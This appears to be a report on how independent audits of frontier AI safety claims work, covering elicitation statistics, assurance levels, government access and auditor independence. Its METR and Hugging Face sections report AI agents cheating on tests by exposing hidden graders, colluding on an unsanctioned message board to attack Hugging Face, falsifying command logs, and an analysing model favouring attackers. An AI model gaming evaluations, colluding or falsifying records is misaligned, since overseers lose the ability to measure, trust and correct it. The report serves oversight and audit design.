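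Finally, the auditor states a conclusion and how confident it is. In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for two threats: the automation of AI research and models replicating themselves out of control. Because METR gave a range, readers can ask whether its judgement would still hold if the true figure were near the top.

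An audit's conclusion also needs expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops holding. For instance, findings about a model without web search would lapse as soon as the developer added web search.

### Why failed attempts prove little

Suppose the auditor asks the model ten times to solve the hardest step of a procedure, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%, so at 95% confidence, ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time.

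The general formula for the highest compatible rate after *n* failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attacker can keep trying, so even a model with a 3% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in works, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right and could take months to find out.

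The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the auditor gives the model 20 tasks and five attempts at each, a model that fails a task once may be likely to fail it every time. The 100 attempts would then provide little more evidence than 20, and 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

Adding questions to a test does not correct for weak elicitation. If the developer's test had 300 questions, a score of 61% would have a margin of error of five to six percentage points either way. With 3,000 questions, the margin would shrink to less than two points. But the same model scores 79% with a search tool, far outside both margins. The larger test would only give a more precise measure of how the model performs without the tool.

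The auditor therefore has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. One clue is whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If better prompts had lifted it from 50% to 56%, and a few more days' work from 56% to 61%, the auditor would have little reason to think 61% was the limit. A reasonable standard is to try at least as hard as a capable attacker would, which may include training the model further on similar problems. But people often find new ways to use a model after its release, so even careful testers can only report what they found with the methods they had. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

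### The four assurance levels

Audits vary widely in how much the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
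| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews with staff | Months at least | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in anything not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, weights and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
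| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the biology claim could report that three weeks of testing had found no evidence of the capability. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could also rule out a stronger model from a large, undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is meant for situations where nobody can assume the company is honest, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

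Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, though these figures were very uncertain. Some of the paper's nearly 50 contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work if the recommendations were adopted.

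The levels are more useful for describing how hard it would have been for a company to mislead its auditor than for measuring how well the auditor tested the model. Most of what AAL-3 and AAL-4 add is protection against concealment, so an AAL-4 audit of a completely honest company could still miss a capability that nobody yet knows how to elicit. More time and deeper access, including access to the weights, should help with elicitation, but the results still depend on the tester's skill.

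### How cheating changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, but the model kept cheating. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run in the same setup.

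METR calculated the result in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on legitimately if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

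Whether an audit should count cheating as a failure depends on the claim. It should if the claim is about whether a model can do a software engineer's job. But if the claim is about hacking, extracting hidden source code may be the skill in question, and counting it as a failure would hide the capability the auditor is looking for.

An auditor who received only the figure of 11.3 hours could repeat the calculation perfectly and still not see how much the result depends on the scoring rule. The auditor should therefore ask who chose the rule and when, and what the result would be under each reasonable alternative. If a developer had set a threshold of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below it under METR's usual rule and far above it if cheating counted as success.

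METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement is sensible but weak as verification, because part of the evidence came from the developer and a trend can't rule out a model that departs from it.

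OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with its restrictions removed), the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. This is roughly the access that AAL-1 calls for. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The access that governments can get

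The European Union has the strongest legal power to look inside a model. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it obtained by written request is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office's written questions of August 2026 could therefore lead to an evaluation if the answers are inadequate.

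Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission specified this access in the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026. The Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and it may inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn the test questions or prepare for the next round.

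The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity. A slow connection could reduce 3,000 attempts to 100. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider their ties to any provider, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months.

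On paper, this access to the model goes beyond AAL-2 and approaches AAL-3. The powers over the company are narrower. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's chapter on evaluations mentions interviewing staff. The AI Office may, however, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. A provider could also cite the Act's exclusion for research models to dispute the Commission's right to examine a model that is not yet on the market.

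Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in nearly the opposite position, with a lot of expertise and no legal power. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. Its list of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements includes the lack of statutory powers for access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee wants a separate regulator with the power to require such verification, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

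Events that autumn supported the committee's warning. In a letter published in September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. Rowe's *MPs on AI* had already reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release.

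Voluntary testing can still produce serious findings. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 cyber test runs. Developers may also share more with a laboratory that can't punish them. But AISI can't make a developer act on what it finds. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that Anthropic had released a model even though AISI had found ways round its safeguards. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model before launch. The release wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses or had good reason to think them tolerable, but the public has no way of knowing whether it did.

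The US government does not publish the results of its voluntary pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June. Officials may learn a great deal from these tests, but a reader of a system card can't tell whether federal testers agreed with it, disagreed or never looked at the capability in question.

### Evaluators inside the company

Another option is to put outside evaluators in the laboratory for long periods. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

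An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen. In the biology example, the evaluator might see the run with the search tool score 79%, and would then know if the company later left that result off the card. The evaluator could also see models that the company uses only internally, and notice when a new version made an earlier result out of date. Brundage and colleagues complain that current assessments are one-off snapshots, a problem that an embedded evaluator could largely fix.

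How well an audit works depends on its terms. An evaluator who is allowed into the building but can't choose which files to open may see little more than an outsider with a good interface. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement, possibly just when the evaluator finds something serious.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an audit after the fact, carried out partly on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions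 and reasoning. They also received the contents of an unsanctioned message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given hacking exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to evade.

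The most important finding for capability testing is that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testers would have missed this if they had tested only one isolated agent, however many times they repeated the test.

The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete, as any auditor relying on a company's files ought to do. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI provided a much broader set. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although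 parts of many transcripts were missing.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but successful tampering might have left no trace. Auditors normally assume that a model has not falsified the logs they read, and this assumption is no longer safe for the most capable agents.

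The investigators also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's response. It also did not cover the agents' use of similar message boards since May or their break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

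The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They found that it tended to favour the attackers. In one case, it summarised an agent's malicious code change without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators checked what they could, but expected some errors to remain. They thought an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

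Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators' 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so the shared date does not mean that one confirmed the other. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' analysis, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

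Commenters on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, were divided. One argued that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that using a participant in the attack to analyse it would fail completely if the models were colluding. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data fell short. Both are right, but OpenAI chose whether to offer the second and third visits, and a regulator would want the power to require them.

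METR had proposed a more ambitious plan in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The researchers would ask what had motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives. OpenAI's seven agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning during the attack, but not how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

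## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can depend on a developer for access as well as money. METR took no payment for evaluating Claude Opus 5.5, but it depended on Anthropic for access to the model and will need the company's cooperation to see the next one.

### Five parts of independence

An auditor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays, who decides what it examines, who may publish the findings, and who checks its work. The usual arrangements differ a lot among four kinds of auditor.

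| | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The company | The board, which approves a plan | The company | The board |
| Hired auditor | The company | The company | The company, by contract | Whoever the contract allows, often only the company | Often nobody |
| Accredited auditor | The company, from an approved list | Usually the company | Partly the accrediting body, through its standards | Depends on the law or the contract | The accrediting body, which can withdraw its approval |
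| Government inspector | The state | The state, or companies through fees | The law and the agency | The agency, within secrecy rules | Courts, the legislature and government auditors |

A government inspector is independent of the company but may still face political pressure. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a damning report about one of them.

Internal audit looks weakest in the table, but it has advantages that external auditors lack. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that examines how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, so that it doesn't answer only to the managers whose work it examines. A company can staff it with employees, outsiders or both. The auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's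 information. They can also work all year, which matters because developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to a figure the paper cites. A yearly audit would have to cover about three releases.

In the biology example, an internal auditor could discover that someone had changed 85% to 61% in the system card and tell the board, but the public would learn of it only if the board or an employee spoke up. Internal audit can't amount to verification, because the developer controls the evidence the audit produces. Gomez and colleagues present it as a complement to external evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make the board or a similar body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, but this part of the Code lets them use their own staff for the work.

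### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Before Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for their study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollution in the plant's air and water.

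The system had more safeguards than most proposals for AI audits. The regulator certified the auditors, renewed their certificates every two years and could withdraw them for false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

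The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
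- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew these back-checks were possible.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

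Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. These showed that 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result might have. Under the new system, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%.

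Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the difference remained, so the new system didn't produce its result simply by attracting more honest auditors. Firms that reported fairly accurately when the researchers assigned them would shade the figures in favor of plants that had hired them.

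Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had routinely ignored bad results.

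In each year, about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted no audit, which was not significantly different from the share under the old system. Some of the plants that submitted no audit had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. Regulators need other ways to deal with missing reports, even though better auditors can correct false ones.

### What the experiment leaves unknown

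Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. The higher fee probably did little by itself, because honest work cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per audit and the new system paid only about 21,000 more.

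The parts may also have depended on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the auditor's readings, and auditors chosen by plants could still win business through a reputation for leniency even if someone did check. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest part of the package therefore can't expect the full effect, and might get none of it.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI, because two teams testing a model can agree only because both tested it badly. In Gujarat, a back-checker could measure the same chimney with the same type of equipment ten days later. If an AI auditor and a back-checker both forgot to give the model a search tool, they might score it at 61% and 62% and both earn the accuracy bonus, although the model could reach 79% with the tool. An AI back-check would need to reward each team for finding more capability than the other,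 as well as for agreeing with it.

There are also far fewer AI developers to audit than there were plants in Gujarat, where an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants would have a 96% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, an auditor with three AI developers as clients would have only a 49% chance, so an authority would do better to repeat some part of every audit.

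### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

None of the main American schemes for AI audits takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. Illinois's SB 315 requires the developer to have a yearly audit from 2028, and the developer will presumably choose and pay the auditor. Under the Act, the audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the disclosure section. That section requires the developer to follow a framework it wrote itself, which also gives it a good deal of influence over the standard.

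The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, goes further by proposing two separate audit duties. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

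| | Yearly compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Who selects | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | Presumably the developer, with disclosure of the verifier's funding |
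| Scope | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
| Who publishes | The developer, within 30 days, with redactions | The same, but officials can have the redactions reviewed |
| Who checks the auditor | No licensing body | The Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence or order another assessment |

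The compliance audit has useful protections. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor would see unredacted records and could interview staff. But the developer could still replace the auditor the following year because it disliked the last report. The ban on paying for results does not remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer, because losing a client costs the auditor money even if each year's fee is fixed.

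The licensed verifier would be in a much stronger position. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one. It would have to list any limits on its access, and warn the department within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The department could order a further assessment to reproduce the findings. This is the closest thing in the bill to a Gujarat back-check, but the bill doesn't make such checks random or routine.

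A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but it might also lead them to bury important warnings among dozens of minor ones, so that they could later point to whichever proved relevant.

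To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, although most of its income would probably come from that industry. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the department. It also requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence and any threats to it.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. That month, OpenAI endorsed the requirement for independent assessment but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had supported a federal audit mandate. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce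 it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

### The California bills and the White House accord

California legislators proposed two bills in 2025 that would change who oversees the auditor. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give a developer an advantage in court if someone sued over an injury or property damage. The Attorney General could withdraw approval from an organisation that lost its independence or whose methods became obsolete. The FRONTIER Act has very similar grounds for revoking a verifier's licence.

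Developers could exploit SB 813's design by choosing the least demanding certifier. They would get the same legal advantage whether the certifier had spent six months on the model or two weeks. The scheme would then depend on whether the Attorney General's staff could tell a thorough certifier from a lax one, which requires much of the expertise that the bill was supposed to draw from outside government.

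AB 1405, a more modest proposal, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The state would at least know who was doing this work, and repeated complaints about one firm could reveal a pattern. But the company being audited would still hire the auditor, and people who see only a redacted summary would rarely know enough to complain.

The accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 relies on the companies even more. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that the accord focuses largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company can therefore decide all five parts of independence for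 itself, and stop the audits later. Voluntary audits may still be useful, particularly if they help companies and auditors work out methods before the Illinois duty begins. Outsiders would need to see each contract to judge how far to trust a favourable result.

### Would auditors go easy on developers?

The argument that developer-paid audits will be lenient has three premises: auditors want repeat business, leniency is hard to detect, and the threat of lawsuits or a ruined reputation is too weak to deter them. Financial auditing is a useful second test of this argument, because companies have hired their own auditors for more than a century, with mixed results.

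The evidence from Gujarat strongly supports the claim about repeat business, and evidence from finance gives it some support. In a 2000 study, Clive Lennox found that British companies used decisions about whether to switch auditors to avoid unfavourable reports. Credit rating agencies provide a cleaner comparison, although rating a bond differs from auditing accounts. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during this period. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

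But wanting to keep a client doesn't always make an auditor lenient. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found in 2001 that large American accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with clients that mattered more to the local office. They reasoned that a mistake over a large client would damage the firm's reputation more.

AI evaluators are often non-profits, and some of their work is unpaid, so they may depend less on repeat business. But they still need access to developers' models. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to a developer's future models. Because there are only a few leading companies, an evaluator that loses access to one can do much less useful work and may struggle to raise donations.

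Leniency is hard to detect in individual audits, even when everyone suspects it is common. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but the regulator couldn't tell which reports were false, so it did little with any of them. In finance, investors may learn that an audit was poor when a company collapses, but a company with flattering accounts can also survive for years. Leniency is probably even harder to detect in AI audits. An auditor who made only a half-hearted attempt to elicit help with a biological weapon from a model would report the same thing as one who tried hard and found nothing, and the difference might never be discovered unless a catastrophe occurred.

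The premise about reputation and liability is the most doubtful. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services. After Enron's fraud came out, clients deserted Andersen, and by the end of 2002 a firm with about 85,000 staff had effectively ceased to exist. An auditor's reputation can collapse quickly, but fear of this did not prevent the failure. More reassuringly, in a 2002 study, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no sign that auditors who earned more in other fees from a struggling client were less likely to warn that it might fail.

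Finance and Gujarat probably differ because the audits have different readers. Investors lose money if accounts are false, so a company can benefit from hiring an auditor they trust. In Gujarat, a plant wanted a document that would satisfy the regulator, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win business. A legally required AI audit looks more like the Gujarat case. Most of a developer's customers want a capable model at a good price, and the people a biological attack would harm may not be customers. An audit that a developer buys voluntarily to convince a bank or hospital would be closer to the financial case.

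The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also face weaker liability than accountants do. The U.S. House of Representatives text makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity has a sensible purpose, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt a small non-profit and few organisations would take the work without protection. But it removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful, and the developer still chooses the auditor.

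Some psychologists go further and argue that auditors become unconsciously biased once they are close to a client, and that no rule can fix this. The results from Gujarat are evidence against that claim, because the same audit firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed. But auditors there spent only about three days a year at each plant, and evaluators who work inside an AI company for months may form closer ties.

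### The case for letting developers choose

Random assignment works when there are many competent auditors, and AI has very few. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together probably had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Auditors also specialise, so random assignment could send experts on deception to examine a claim about biology. An incompetent auditor that was fully independent would be worse than a competent one with some conflicts of interest, because it would miss the dangerous capability and its independence would make people trust the result more.

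A developer also has a legitimate interest in who sees its model's weights. A thief with a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody could recall the copy. An auditor with poor computer security, or one whose staff might soon join a rival, could therefore create a serious danger. The factories in Gujarat faced no comparable risk when an auditor took a water sample.

The state can't easily do the work itself either. Public bodies hire slowly and usually can't match the salaries at AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, shows that a government can build a capable team, but Brundage and colleagues describe its American counterpart as having substantially fewer resources. Rotating auditors regularly could also waste scarce knowledge. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common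 in the first three years an auditor worked with a company, possibly because new auditors don't know where to look.

These are good reasons not to copy Gujarat's lottery exactly, but they don't justify leaving all five parts of independence to the developer. An authority could propose three qualified auditors, let the developer reject one for stated security reasons, and choose between the other two. The auditor could inspect the weights on the developer's own computers, under the developer's security rules, as the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would already allow. Another partial model is the listed American company, where a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts, hires the auditor.

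Payment is easier to change than selection, because paying auditors from a central pool doesn't require more experts. An audit at AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, would cost about $1 million or somewhat more, which is about 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a large developer under the state laws. Each developer could pay a fee to the pool, which would pay the auditor whatever the result. Brundage and colleagues list this option along with payment by insurers, who would lose money if they underestimated a risk. They don't recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on which works. They do want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited.

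Even with the shortage of experts, a law could also give auditors the right to publish, or require them to send their full findings to the authority and the developer at the same time. Checking the auditors' work is harder, because it needs some of the same scarce people. But a government team could repeat one important test from each audit with far fewer staff than doing the full audits would take. If the team found a capability that an auditor had missed, the authority would have a reason to look again at that auditor's other clients.

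## Choosing what to audit, and how much gets audited

Even a skilled, independent auditor can't catch a false claim in a system card they never open. Audit coverage is the share of developers, models or claims that auditors examine in a given period. Auditors can examine every developer but only a very small share of their claims.

### Coverage of developers, models and claims

Suppose five frontier developers each release four models a year, and each model's system card makes 30 safety claims. An auditor visits every developer, picks its best-known model and tests 12 claims from that model's card.

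| Level | Audited | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Models | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Claims | 60 | 600 | 10% |

An official could truthfully announce that every frontier developer had been audited, even though nobody had tested any of the 450 claims about the other 15 models. One of those models might be cheap and have weak safeguards. If the auditor instead tested all 120 claims by a single developer, the share of claims tested would double to 20%, but the other four developers would not be audited that year.

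The share of claims audited can mislead too, because some claims matter much more than others. If a card makes 29 claims about matters such as political bias and invented facts and one about biological weapons, an auditor could test 29 of the 30 and still skip the most important one. Sampling claims also won't reveal omissions, such as the unreported run with a search tool.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover much that never appears in a system card, such as computing hardware, information security and how a company makes decisions about safety. An audit could test all 600 claims and still not examine these areas.

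### What 60 random tests would catch

Now suppose the auditor draws the 60 claims at random from all 600, three of which are false. Assume for now that testing a false claim always exposes it. The chance of missing all three is 540/600 × 539/599 × 538/598, or about 73%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 27%. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to test about 380 claims.

The assumption is optimistic because weak elicitation can make a false claim look true. If each test exposed a false claim only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 14%.

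Suppose all 60 audited claims pass. Even if the tests are perfect, as many as 27 of the 600 claims could still be false, at 95% confidence. The auditor could fairly report that false claims are not very common, but not that there are none.

Choosing two models at random and testing all 30 claims about each would be cheaper, because the auditor would have to set up only two models. The auditor would find the same number of false claims on average. But if one careless team had written all three false claims into the same card, the auditor would have a 10% chance of finding all three and a 90% chance of finding none.

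### How a risk score changes the odds

Risk-based selection means choosing what to audit by the estimated likelihood or severity of a violation. For example, an auditor might use a score to put 100 claims in a high-risk group and 500 in a low-risk group, then randomly select 50 from the first and 10 from the second to test.

| Where the three false claims are | Chance of catching at least one: 60 tests at random | Chance of catching at least one: 50 high-risk and 10 low-risk tests |
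|---|---|---|
| All in the high-risk group | 27% | 88% |
| Two high-risk, one low-risk | 27% | 76% |
| One high-risk, two low-risk | 27% | 52% |
| All in the low-risk group | 27% | 6% |

With a good score, an auditor finds many more violations for the same work. In the second row, the auditor would find about one false claim a year on average, compared with 0.3 using purely random tests. A score unrelated to where the false claims were would do no harm, because the average chance would still be 27%.

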